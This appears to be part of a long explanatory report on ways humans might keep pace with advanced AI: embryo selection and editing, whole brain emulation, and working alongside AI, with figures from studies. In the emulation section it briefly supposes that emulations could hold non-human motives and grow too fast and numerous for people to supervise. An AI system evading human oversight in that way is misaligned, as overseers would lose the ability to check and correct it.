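Herasight's score loses only about an eighth of its accuracy when comparing siblings, while the score in the twin study lost half. Differences in the samples and in how the scores were built may explain the gap. Herasight, for example, left education data out of its score because it predicts less well within families. But the company hasn't published its full method, so outsiders can't rebuild the score and test it on other families. Until someone does, it would be reasonable to treat seven points as the top of the range.

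The embryo with the highest expected IQ may not turn out to be the smartest. If Nucleus's 19% figure is right, the higher-scoring of two siblings would be the more intelligent about 64% of the time. Freedom Bunker reported that a week before Nucleus launched the model, the advertising industry's watchdog recommended that the company stop implying it could accurately pick the smartest embryo. Nucleus said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that doctors should not yet use polygenic embryo screening. Polyakov (2026) also called the benefits "likely minimal" in *Want a tall, smart child*.

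### From one family to a generation

Exame reports that IVF accounts for 2.8% of births in the United States. If every one of those children gained five points, the generation's average would rise by 0.14 points. Cost is one reason to expect a much smaller rise. Screening can cost up to $50,000 on top of IVF, according to NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026), and the companies that offer it have so far helped produce dozens or perhaps hundreds of babies.

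A small gain in average IQ makes a bigger proportional difference at the top of the range. About one child in 740 has an IQ above 145. If the average were five points higher, one in 260 would, almost three times as many. Steve Hsu, who co-founded the screening company Genomic Prediction, had this kind of effect in mind when he said people would want a tool that tripled a child's chance of getting into MIT (quoted in Martschenko and Trejo, 2026, *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*).

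Even if all of the roughly 100,000 American IVF babies born each year gained five IQ points, only about 250 more of them would have an IQ above 145. About 4,900 American babies a year already reach that level. The extra 250 would be useful, but they would increase the number of very able people born each year by only about 5 percent.

### Choosing chromosomes instead of embryos

Selection among embryos is weak because even the best embryo contains many chromosomes that are worse than the ones its siblings inherited. Each parent has 23 pairs of chromosomes and passes on one from each pair, so an embryo inherits 46. A laboratory that could choose the better chromosome from every pair would achieve a much larger gain than one that could only choose among whole embryos.

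Suppose all 46 chromosomes contribute equally to the differences between siblings, and ignore the way that parents' chromosomes swap segments before they are passed on. If whole embryos have an SD of σ, each chromosome has an SD of σ/√46. On average, the better copy beats a random pick by about 0.8 of that SD, so the total gain is

$$46 \times 0.8 \times \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{46}} \approx 5.4\,\sigma$$

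compared with 1.54σ for the best of ten embryos. With a 12% score, that means about 20 IQ points instead of 5.7. The true figure would be a little lower because chromosomes differ in size.

Biologists have moved single chromosomes between cultured cells since the 1970s, but nobody can assemble a chosen set and make an embryo from it. Berkeley Genomics Project's *Methods for strong human germline engineering* describes three obstacles: chromosomes are too small to move easily with a needle, sorting machines may break the DNA, and the DNA in sperm is packed so tightly that it is hard to reach.

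### Several generations in a dish

Breeders improve crops and livestock by selecting in every generation. Iterated embryo selection would do the same with human cells:

1. Make embryos from several couples and score them.
2. Take stem cells from the best ones.
3. Turn the stem cells into eggs and sperm.
4. Fertilise the eggs to make new embryos, score those, and repeat.

A round of embryo selection might take months, whereas a human generation takes 25 years or more. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos in each round would add at most 65 IQ points after five rounds and 130 after ten. With a polygenic score that explains 12% of the variance in IQ, the gain per round would be about half what they assumed.

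In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen favours selecting among cultured cells instead of embryos. The method relies on meiosis, the cell division that makes eggs and sperm, which shuffles the chromosomes and leaves one from each pair. If scientists could trigger meiosis in cells that keep growing in a dish, they could score the resulting half-sets of chromosomes, fuse two high-scoring ones into a new cell, and repeat the process. He estimates that this could eventually provide more than 10 SDs of selection on the polygenic score for very roughly $100,000 and a few months' work.

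Both methods depend on steps that scientists have achieved in mice but only partly in humans. In 2016, a Japanese team led by Katsuhiko Hayashi turned cells from a mouse's tail into stem cells and then into eggs, and some of the eggs grew into healthy pups after fertilisation. The team also repeated the cycle by making eggs from the stem cells of the resulting embryos, though only a few per cent of the embryos became pups. In humans, researchers have made the early precursors of eggs and sperm and have taken stem cells partway through meiosis.

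In 2025, researchers at Oregon Health & Science University tried a different route, putting nuclei from skin cells into donated eggs and making the eggs discard half of the transferred chromosomes. After fertilisation, about 9% of the 82 eggs developed for roughly six days, but the embryos had abnormal chromosomes and the team did not try to start a pregnancy.

Eggs made from stem cells would help even without repeated rounds of selection, because couples could choose from hundreds of embryos instead of a handful. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight considers the technology a priority for this reason, according to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*. By the formula, if a genetic score explains 12% of the variance in IQ, the best of 100 embryos would be about nine points above the couple's average embryo.

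### Editing hundreds of variants at once

Multiplex editing changes many variants directly. A laboratory would edit a batch of sites in cultured stem cells, grow individual cells into colonies, sequence each colony, keep one with the right changes and no harmful errors, and repeat. *How to Make Superbabies* describes a plan like this for changing traits from diabetes risk to intelligence. Editing errors would matter less than in an adult brain, because the laboratory could discard colonies with harmful errors.

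Berry (2025), in *Designer Babies*, also argues for editing stem cells, because he considers injecting the editing molecules straight into an embryo unreliable. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui used injection to produce the first gene-edited babies, whose birth he announced in 2018. He was trying to disable one gene, but the result was unintended mutations and different edits in different cells of the same embryo.

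Researchers have since changed about 2,600 places in a human stem cell, but they did this by targeting a sequence that repeats many times in the genome. Raising intelligence would require hundreds of different targets. The American company eGenesis has bred pigs with 69 edits to supply kidneys for human transplants, but 59 of those edits disabled copies of the same virus.

Knowing where to edit is another problem. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so a study may link a variant to intelligence only because it sits near the one that has the effect. Embryo selection works with whole stretches of DNA, so it usually captures both. Editing a single letter does not change intelligence if it is the wrong letter. The Berkeley Genomics Project, which Benson-Tilsen helped to found, adds that an edited letter might work badly with its neighbours, although it has heard that this may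 not be a serious concern.

| Step | In mice | In humans |
|---|---|---|
| Choose among IVF embryos by score | Possible | On sale, with babies born |
| Make working eggs from stem cells | Done, with healthy pups | Early precursors only |
| Build an embryo from chosen chromosomes | Not done | Single transfers between cultured cells |
| Edit hundreds of different sites and produce a healthy birth | Not done | Not done |

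### Getting the cell ready to become a baby

Benson-Tilsen thinks the main bottleneck is putting a cell in the right epigenetic state. He considers present scores good enough and thinks that making a cell with the desired genome is "probably not that hard."

Chemical marks on DNA control which genes are active, and eggs and sperm each have their own pattern of marks. For at least a hundred genes, these marks determine whether a child uses the mother's copy or the father's, and normally only one is active. If both copies are active or neither is, the embryo may die, or the child may have a disorder such as Angelman syndrome, which causes severe intellectual disability. Stem cells in a dish don't have the pattern of an egg or a sperm, and they can lose some of the marks they started with. Even if a laboratory gave a stem cell an excellent genome, it might therefore have no safe way to turn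 that cell into a child.

The body solves this problem by erasing the old marks in the cells that will become eggs and sperm and then writing new ones. In 2024, Mitinori Saitou's laboratory in Kyoto got human cells through much of the erasing stage in a dish. Nobody has reproduced the rest of the process. One alternative is to use chromosomes from natural eggs and sperm, which already have the right marks. This is a large part of why the Berkeley Genomics Project is interested in chromosome selection. Another is to edit the stem cells that produce sperm and put them back in the testes, but the unedited cells already there would probably outcompete the edited ones.

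Growing cells for a long time also causes mutations, and those that help a cell thrive in a dish often promote cancer. Sequencing can catch many of these, but checking that the epigenetic marks are right is harder, and a subtle mistake might not show until years after birth. Berkeley Genomics Project wants a research centre to test the methods on monkeys or other primates first. It thinks strong methods could be feasible within two decades, but admits that non-biologists, including its own author, tend to underestimate the difficulties.

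### Would ten standard deviations be enough?

Benson-Tilsen chose his goal of 7 SDs, or 105 IQ points above average, because he thinks that making advanced AI safe will require solving philosophical problems that nobody alive can solve in time. His method would provide 10 SDs of "raw selection," meaning 10 SDs on the polygenic score. To convert this into IQ, he multiplies by the correlation between the two. Existing scores explain more than 12% of the variation, which is more than one ninth, so the correlation is at least a third:

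$$10 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{9}} \approx 3.3\ \text{SDs} = 50\ \text{IQ points}$$

That would be an enormous change, but less than half of his goal. Bringing the average child to 7 SDs would take either 21 SDs of raw selection or a score that explained about half of the variation in IQ. Children of exceptional parents would need less selection because they would start from a higher expected IQ.

He might not need the average child to reach 7 SDs, though, because the children would still differ. If their average were 3.3 SDs and they varied about as much as other people, roughly one in 20,000 would be above 7 SDs, or about 50 in a million. The present world population probably includes no one at that level.

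The loss of accuracy that affects embryo selection affects these figures too. Changing a child's DNA does not change the parents' income, so only the direct effect of the variants counts. Using the twin study's figure of 0.15, a raw selection of 10 SDs would add 1.5 SDs of IQ, or about 22 points. Using Herasight's corrected figure of 0.46, it would add about 68 points. Berkeley Genomics Project acknowledges this and says its IQ estimates would fall in proportion if the causal correlation were lower than it assumed.

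The calculation also assumes that effects keep adding up far outside the range anyone has observed. The twin study tested for a nonlinear relationship between score and ability and found none, but a sample of several thousand people contains hardly anyone more than 4 SDs from the average. A score 10 SDs above average would occur by chance in about one person in 10²³.

A genome 10 SDs above average could differ from an average one only in having more of the helpful variants that are already common. Suppose 10,000 variants matter equally, and each has a helpful and an unhelpful version that are equally common. An average person would have 10,000 helpful copies out of a possible 20,000, with an SD of about 71. Someone 10 SDs above average would have about 10,700.

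Animal breeding gives some support for extrapolating. A modern broiler chicken weighs about four times as much at eight weeks as a 1950s breed raised on the same feed, so breeders have moved the average far beyond the original range. The birds also suffer from weak legs and heart failure. Breeders worked over dozens of generations and could drop any line that did badly, but a laboratory that made a 10 SD change in one step would discover the side effects in the first children.

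Strong selection would therefore probably raise intelligence a good deal, but there is little basis for estimating how much. A smaller first step, such as 2 or 3 SDs on the score, would stay within the range already found in people and show whether the predictions were accurate.

### The law and the companies

Most governments treat selection and editing differently. American law leaves clinics and companies largely free to screen embryos for any trait. Britain allows embryo testing only for serious medical conditions, but some British couples have got their embryos' genetic data from the clinic and had American companies rank the embryos.

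Editing faces much tighter limits. A 2020 survey led by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis found 75 countries that prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo and none that expressly allowed it.

- **United States:** no statute bans heritable editing outright, but since 2015 Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that involves it. Private laboratories can still edit embryos for research in many states.
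- **United Kingdom:** the law forbids placing an edited embryo in a woman, and researchers need a licence to edit one in the laboratory.
- **European Union:** the rules on clinical trials exclude gene therapies that change a person's inheritable DNA, and many member states have bans of their own.
- **China:** a court imprisoned He Jiankui for three years, and in 2021 the government made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

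*Heritable Human Genome Editing* (National Academies, 2020), a report by an international commission, concluded that basic research had to come before any clinical use and that only serious single-gene diseases were suitable for the first cases. In 2025, three gene-therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing.

Several American start-ups have begun work anyway. Preventive, which raised about $30 million from investors including Sam Altman, and Manhattan Genomics both say they want to prevent inherited disease. Bootstrap Bio has been more open about eventually offering enhancement. Berry's company, Heritage Molecular, is working on the stem-cell approach. None of them has announced a pregnancy, and Anomaly told SynBioBeta that multiplex editing "may be quite a few years away."

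## Would running a human brain on a computer close the gap?

Whole brain emulation means building a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to think as that brain does. It is the only proposal that would give a human mind the main advantages of software: speed, copies and backups. It is also the furthest from working. Nobody has yet faithfully emulated any animal, not even a worm with 302 neurons.

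Suppose someone emulated the brain of the grid engineer from the control room. Faster chips could speed up her thinking. During a storm, the grid company could run a hundred copies of her, each with all her training. It could also save a copy before software took over her job, and start that copy ten years later with her skills intact.

Copying a competent engineer's emulated brain would not raise her peak ability, so a hundred copies may all miss a solution that the AI finds. Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* points out that someone would still have to work out what makes an emulated brain smarter. That might be easier in software, where researchers could inspect every neuron, change one copy and compare it with another.

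*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) distinguishes simulation, which reproduces what a system does, from emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of that behavior. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer well, but if you asked about a childhood event that the diary left out, it would probably make up an answer. An emulation would either remember the event or report that it didn't.

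*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* lists three requirements: scan the brain, turn the scan into a working model, and run the model on a powerful enough computer. People would need to know what each part of the brain does and how it affects the others, but not how the brain produces thought. The approach only works if there is a level of detail below which nothing important happens. Programmers can emulate an old computer without simulating its electrons, but nobody knows where the equivalent cutoff is in a brain, or whether there is one.

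### Scanning: from a fly to a person

To map a brain's wiring, researchers preserve the brain chemically after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The table lists the largest finished or partial brain maps for three species, from the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues.

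| Tissue | Neurons | Share of the brain | Checking by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult fruit fly brain | about 140,000 | All | Complete, after 33 person-years |
| Mouse cortex, 1 mm³ | about 120,000 | 0.2% | A small fraction |
| Human cortex, 1 mm³ | about 16,000 | Less than a millionth | 104 neurons |

The human brain has 86 billion neurons, about 600,000 times as many as the fly's, and takes up about 30 million times the volume.

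In June 2026, *Nature* published a map of how the fly's central nervous system connects with the rest of its body. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, the map challenges the idea that the brain controls behaviour centrally. An emulation of the brain alone might therefore leave out part of what produces the animal's behaviour.

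Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and checking the result another $7–21 billion. In the human sample, experts spent more than 3.5 hours checking each neuron. At that rate, checking a whole human brain would take 300 billion hours, or a year's work for about 150 million people.

AI is improving this part fastest. The total cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the survey, projects about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would bring the total down to $86 billion. Both totals may be too low, because human neurons are larger and more complicated than a fish larva's.

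A dead brain shows only structure, so researchers also need to record living neurons to learn how they behave. Nobody has recorded 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about 80% of a zebrafish larva's brain, half of a worm's neurons and 1% of a mouse's. Light scatters in brain tissue, so even the best microscopes can resolve individual cells only to a depth of about 1.5 millimetres. Researchers would have to infer most of a human brain's activity from its structure.

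### Modelling: what a wiring map leaves out

Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans since 1986, but they still haven't emulated its nervous system faithfully. The diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly one affects another. Electron microscopes also reveal little about the molecules at each connection, which help determine whether a signal excites or quiets the next neuron. Some of this missing information can be recovered. In 2021, Holler and colleagues showed that the size of a synapse (the junction between two neurons) predicts its strength in part of the mouse cortex. A newer method swells the tissue so that an ordinary microscope can resolve synapses, and it can also label about 20 proteins.

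The slow processes behind learning are a harder problem. Neuroscientists have good equations for how a neuron responds within milliseconds, but learning also involves slower changes. Over minutes and hours, experience strengthens some synapses and weakens others, and over days or weeks the brain grows new ones and removes old ones. These changes depend on gene activity and protein production inside the cell. Researchers can't easily watch them across a brain, because the methods that capture synapses in enough detail destroy the tissue, so each brain can be imaged only once. Benson-Tilsen says that little is known about anything in a neuron that takes longer than about five seconds, and that most people working on emulation aren't studying it.

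A model without these processes could not form lasting memories. The emulated engineer might answer a question about a substation she already knew, but she couldn't learn the layout of a new one, so she would be poorly suited to keeping pace with a system that keeps changing.

A model with slightly wrong learning rules might be worse. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, compares the likely result to the effects of long-term drug use, with altered moods, learning and personality. Nobody knows how many laboratory measurements of how neurons change are necessary, but the post estimates that a million would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion.

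Matching some recordings doesn't prove that a brain model is right. The Blue Brain Project, which began in 2005, modeled 4.2 million neurons in a rat's cortex and reproduced several laboratory results. The project had no map of the actual wiring, so it placed connections by statistical rules. Very different settings can produce similar activity in such a model, but they may produce different activity when conditions change.

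### Computing: how fast would the copy think?

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating a human brain would take about 10¹⁸ operations per second if simple model neurons were enough, and 10²² if the model had to track electrical currents within each neuron. They gave two projections of when a billion dollars would buy the smaller amount, 2008 and 2023, and the later one was about right. El Capitan, an American supercomputer completed in 2024, exceeds 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, and machines of its class cost about $600 million.

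Of the requirements for emulating a human brain, computing power is the closest to being met. In 2024 a team simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics chips, at about 1/120 of the speed of a real brain. This tested the hardware rather than emulating a brain, because nobody has a complete map of a human brain's wiring.

A faithful emulation might not be much faster than a person. The LessWrong post, whose author used the AI system Claude for many of the calculations, estimates that each emulation would occupy about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mostly to hold the state of its synapses in memory. The model would advance in steps of 0.1 milliseconds of brain time. To run at *N* times human speed, the chips would have to finish each step in

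$$\frac{100}{N}\ \text{microseconds}$$

Updating the neurons takes about 11 microseconds per step, but running at ten times human speed would allow only 10, and the chips also need time to exchange signals. The post estimates a maximum of about five times human speed, costing $40,000 an hour. More chips would help up to a point, but at a hundred times human speed each step would last one microsecond, about as long as a signal takes to travel between chips and back.

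These are rough limits for present hardware, and purpose-built chips might do much better. If they don't, emulation is much less appealing as a way to match advanced AI, because an engineer who thinks five times faster is still much slower than software that recommends a new grid layout in under a second.

### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026, the San Francisco start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly controlled by a model of a fly's brain. Eon's chief executive seemed to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly, according to Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* quotes Eon's goal as "Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence."

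The virtual fly followed taste cues towards food, stopped to clean its antennae when virtual dust built up, and then ate. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that every 15 milliseconds, the software turned events in the virtual world into activity in the matching sensory neurons and updated the brain model. It then read the activity of a few of the neurons that carry commands to the body and passed the result to separate programs that moved the legs.

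The brain model came from a 2024 study by Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, and colleagues. They took the wiring from the fly map and fitted only one number, which set how strongly every synapse acts. They chose it so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons would make a feeding neuron fire at about 80% of its maximum. The model then got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right, mostly about feeding and grooming. This suggests that wiring alone explains a good deal about some circuits.

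The body's behavior depended much more on human choices. Eon's team set by hand how strongly each command neuron affected movements such as turning, and used only a handful of the more than 1,000 such neurons in a fly. The programs that moved the legs had already learned to walk by imitating real flies, so the brain model could trigger turning or grooming but didn't coordinate the fly's steps. Eon calls the model's visual activity "decorative" because it had little effect on what the fly did. Learning, hunger and hormones were largely missing.

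Two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained the combination to walk. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga said that even a random network might produce a walking fly if connected the way Eon's was. Convincing walking is therefore poor evidence that a fly's brain is in control. Grooming and feeding are better evidence, but Shiu's model had already reproduced the brain activity behind them without a body. Shiu conceded that Eon's fly was "not a full blown copy." Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reported that Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, said he had warned the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence.

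The survey's summary gives a more hopeful forecast for the next step: emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars. For humans, the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation?* estimates "a few decades."

### Would the emulation be you, and would you be in charge?

The scanning methods described here destroy the brain, so a volunteer would want to know whether the emulation would be her or only someone like her. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 that a computer with the same functional organisation as a conscious brain would also be conscious. He was less sure that it would be the same person. If a scan left the original unharmed, there would be two people afterwards, and the original would have good reason to think she hadn't moved into the computer. It's hard to see how killing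 her would change that. But if doctors replaced 1% of her brain each month with a working electronic equivalent, there would be no obvious month in which she ceased to exist. Chalmers thought a gradual transfer was the safest kind.

Susan Schneider, another philosopher, is more pessimistic. In her 2019 book *Artificial You*, she objects to the view that a person is a pattern of information, because a computer can run the same pattern many times but one person can't be many people. She concludes that someone who uploads may die and leave a copy behind.

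The economist Robin Hanson mostly set these questions aside in *The Age of Em* (2016) and asked what a society of emulations would be like. He expected most emulations to be copies of fewer than a thousand very productive people, and a typical one to run about a thousand times faster than a human brain. Ordinary humans would lose their jobs to emulations and live off investments.

For keeping pace with AI, identity matters less than whether the emulation shares the original's aims and keeps them. A copy that did could look after the grid on people's behalf even if Schneider is right. But in Hanson's world, most people would depend on emulations too fast and numerous for them to supervise, much as they would with AI. Having once been human wouldn't guarantee that the emulations deserved trust, especially after years of an existence no human has experienced. Somebody else could also own the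 hardware, as with Kurzweil's simulated neurons, and so control the emulations.

### Could a partial success produce a new AI?

Benson-Tilsen worries that an incomplete emulation would be a major advance in AI. On the roadmap's scale of success, a model that behaves and learns like a human in general comes one level before a model of a particular person. A project that stopped at the earlier level would have built a human-level AI that was not a copy of anyone and whose size was not limited by a skull.

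An emulated brain might also lack human values. Benson-Tilsen says that the structures beneath the cortex have an especially large role in what people value, and that these structures have more varied cells than the cortex, so modelling them accurately would take more work. If researchers filled the gaps with whatever made the model run, the result could have human-like intelligence but quite different motives.

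The problem could arise even earlier. *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'* (Shulman, 2023) suggests that understanding pieces of the brain, such as the algorithms in small columns of cortex, could help engineers build advanced AI before anyone could emulate a specific person.

If Sandberg and Bostrom are right that researchers can copy a brain with little understanding of how it thinks, AI engineers may find little to borrow from the work. The LessWrong post estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day, because neuroscience contributes so little to current AI. The estimate is very rough, but AI companies have made most of their recent progress by means other than neuroscience. The danger of speeding up AI seems small for research on flies and mice. It would grow if a project came close to a working emulation of a human brain, unless, as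 Shulman thinks likely, advanced AI already existed and had done much of the work.

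## Does working with AI make people more capable or more dependent?

Drugs, implants, gene editing and emulation would all change a brain or copy one, and the strongest versions don't exist yet. Working with an AI system needs no surgery, and hundreds of millions of people already do it. On average, people do better at a task with AI than without it. But when the AI is better at the task than the person, the two together usually do worse than the AI alone. Some people also seem to do worse after losing access to the AI than they did before they started using it.

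### Are people with AI already enhanced?

In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers described an imaginary man called Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps a notebook of everything he needs to remember. When he wants to go to a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook instead of recalling it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind, because we would call it memory if it did the same job inside his head, and its location shouldn't matter.

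Clark has since applied the idea to generative AI. It may be the strongest reason to think that people can keep pace with AI without biological enhancement. If a person and her tools make up one mind, then an AI system enhances the person who uses it, and every upgrade to the AI upgrades her too, so she could not fall behind it.

Altman's view that the merge has already begun is a looser version of this. The World Economic Forum's *Forget AI. The real revolution could be IA* predicted in 2017 that strictly human IQ might disappear within a few decades, and that "augmented IQ" would measure how well people combine their brains with machines. Albrecht (2024), in *The Case for Cyborgs*, argued that joining people to machines would go further than building machines to replace them. She expected AI models to plateau soon, which would have left people with more to contribute, but the models have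 kept improving.

Clark and Chalmers count a tool as part of the mind only if it meets certain conditions. Otto's notebook qualifies partly because he always has it with him and believes what he reads in it without checking. Believing it is fairly harmless because he wrote it himself, but he wouldn't have written an AI's answers. A grid engineer who believed her software as readily might count as having a larger mind, but she would be useless as a check on the software.

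### What happens when people and AI share a task

If people become more capable as AI improves, a person working with an AI should do at least as well as the AI alone. Testing this requires scores for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that reported all three.

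| Comparison | Average difference, in SDs |
|---|---|
| Pair against person alone | +0.64 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

Adding a person improved on the AI's results when the person was better than the AI, but when the AI was better, it did better alone on the measures the researchers used.

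In most of these experiments, people chose from a fixed set of options, and in over 95% of the systems the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. In a smaller group, people created something, such as a text or an image. In those experiments, the human-AI pair outperformed the better of the two working alone by 0.19 SD, though the sample was small enough for this to be chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work involves a lot of routine filling-in that an AI can do while the person supplies the idea. In the decision tasks, the person and the AI usually each did the whole task, and the person then had to resolve any disagreement.

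Few of those experiments used the kind of AI people now use. The same researchers therefore built a self-updating review of experiments on generative AI, in which AI agents find the papers and extract the numbers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). In its October 2026 results, drawn from 420 papers, human-AI pairs beat people alone by 0.53 SD but did 0.35 SD worse than the better of the two working alone. The shortfall was smaller when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, although those experiments may have differed in other ways. The researchers checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage, so some of the numbers could be wrong. But the pattern matches their earlier review, which they did by hand on almost entirely different studies.

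In a 2024 trial, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave difficult cases to 50 doctors. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those who couldn't scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored about 90%. In a study published in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues tested how well 1,298 members of the British public could identify illnesses from written descriptions. Chatbots given the descriptions directly named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same chatbots named one in less than 35%, no better than people who used whatever they normally would at home. Many of the chatbot users left out important symptoms or ignored a correct suggestion.

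Peer review is slow, so nearly all of this evidence concerns models that their makers have since replaced. Newer models are stronger, and people may also have become better at using them. But if the split in the table still holds, better models will increase the number of tasks where a person's involvement makes the result worse.

### Knowing which answers are wrong

Suppose the grid software answers 100 yes-or-no questions about whether it is safe to switch a line and gets 90 right. An engineer reviews every answer and can reverse it. She is fairly good at this, reversing six of the ten wrong answers, but she also reverses nine of the 90 right ones. The pair ends up with 87 right answers, three fewer than the software alone.

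In general, if the software is right with probability *a*, and the engineer reverses a share *h* of its wrong answers and a share *f* of its right ones, then

$$\text{pair's accuracy} = a(1-f) + (1-a)h$$

which is higher than *a* only when

$$\frac{h}{f} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

To improve on software that is right 90% of the time, she has to be more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one. She is six times as likely (0.6 ÷ 0.1). In the next table, her skill stays the same and the software changes.

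| Software's right answers, out of 100 | Errors she corrects | Right answers she spoils | Pair's right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 18 | 7 | 81 |
| 90 | 6 | 9 | 87 |
| 99 | 0.6 | 9.9 | 89.7 |

The reviewer and the software score higher together as the software improves, which partly supports the idea that people become more capable as AI improves. But their combined score can't go above 90, because she always changes a tenth of the software's right answers to wrong ones. She raises the score of mediocre software by 11 points and lowers the score of excellent software by nine, even though she hasn't become any worse at her job.

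Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which an AI was 73% accurate on each of several tasks, with the same interface and pool of participants. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy on their own and 69% with the AI's help, which was still worse than the AI alone. When identifying birds, they were 81% accurate on their own and 90% with the AI. Apparently, people knew enough about birds to tell when the AI was wrong, but they mostly couldn't tell when it was wrong about hotel reviews.

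A sensible engineer would intervene less often as the software got better. That would limit the damage her interventions do, but she would also catch fewer errors, and if she never intervened, the software would make all the decisions. Carl Shulman has remarked that such a pairing of engineer and software becomes in effect an AI system.

She could do better with an independent test such as the load-flow calculation, which raises *h* without raising *f* much. The example also assumes all errors are equally serious. If one of the software's ten wrong answers would black out a city, it may be worth spoiling nine right answers to catch it. So average accuracy is a poor reason to remove people from work where a few errors would be disastrous and people can catch them.

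### How long did people add anything in chess?

Chess has the longest record of people working with a machine that can beat them. In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov, then the world champion. Thirteen months later, Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both players could consult a computer. History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event* explains that they used the programs to explore where each candidate move might lead. The match ended 3–3. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a few weeks earlier, so the computers seem to have cancelled out much of his advantage.

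In 2005 an online "freestyle" tournament let people enter with any combination of humans and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a computer and a good process could beat a strong computer alone, or a strong player with a computer and a worse process. According to *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, each side in these tournaments had 60 to 90 minutes, plus extra seconds for every move. That was long enough to run several programs on the same position and investigate where they disagreed.

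Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) says that people in human-computer chess teams mainly chose which program to trust when the programs gave conflicting advice, and rarely added their own chess judgement. In terms of the grid example, they could tell which of the machine's answers were wrong, and they had a second machine to help.

As chess programs improved, they left fewer errors for people to find. Naroditsky's *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?* describes a proposal to test whether a grandmaster could make up the difference between a weaker program and a stronger one. In August 2014 Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world, tried something similar. He played two games against Stockfish with help from Rybka, an older program, and lost one and drew one. Two games prove very little, but *ai chess (2026)*, a rough history on a personal website,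 also says that people stopped adding strength around 2014. Marginal Revolution reports that when switching between programs helps today, another program chooses which to use.

The exact date is uncertain, and so is the claim that a human now adds nothing. Nobody seems to have run a long match between a top program and the same program assisted by a grandmaster. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use computers, nearly all games between the best players end in draws, so a small human contribution could exist without affecting the results. Even so, a person who had "merged" with a chess program in 2005 and kept upgrading it would now play superb chess, but almost none of the strength would be hers.

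### What remains when the AI is switched off?

Otto keeps his notebook in his pocket, but most people reach an AI system over the internet, on terms its owner can change, so it matters what they could do without it. What they would have to do depends on why they lost it. If the grid software crashes, the engineers have to cope for some hours. If they find it has been giving bad advice, they may have to manage without it for months and also recheck its past decisions. If the owner withholds it, perhaps in a dispute over price, the engineers' unaided ability determines how long the grid company can refuse the owner's terms.

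Some people lose ability after a period of working with AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that began using such a tool in late 2021 for some procedures but not others. In procedures without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients during the three months before the tool arrived, and in 22.4% during the three months after (summarised in Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). Each doctor had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

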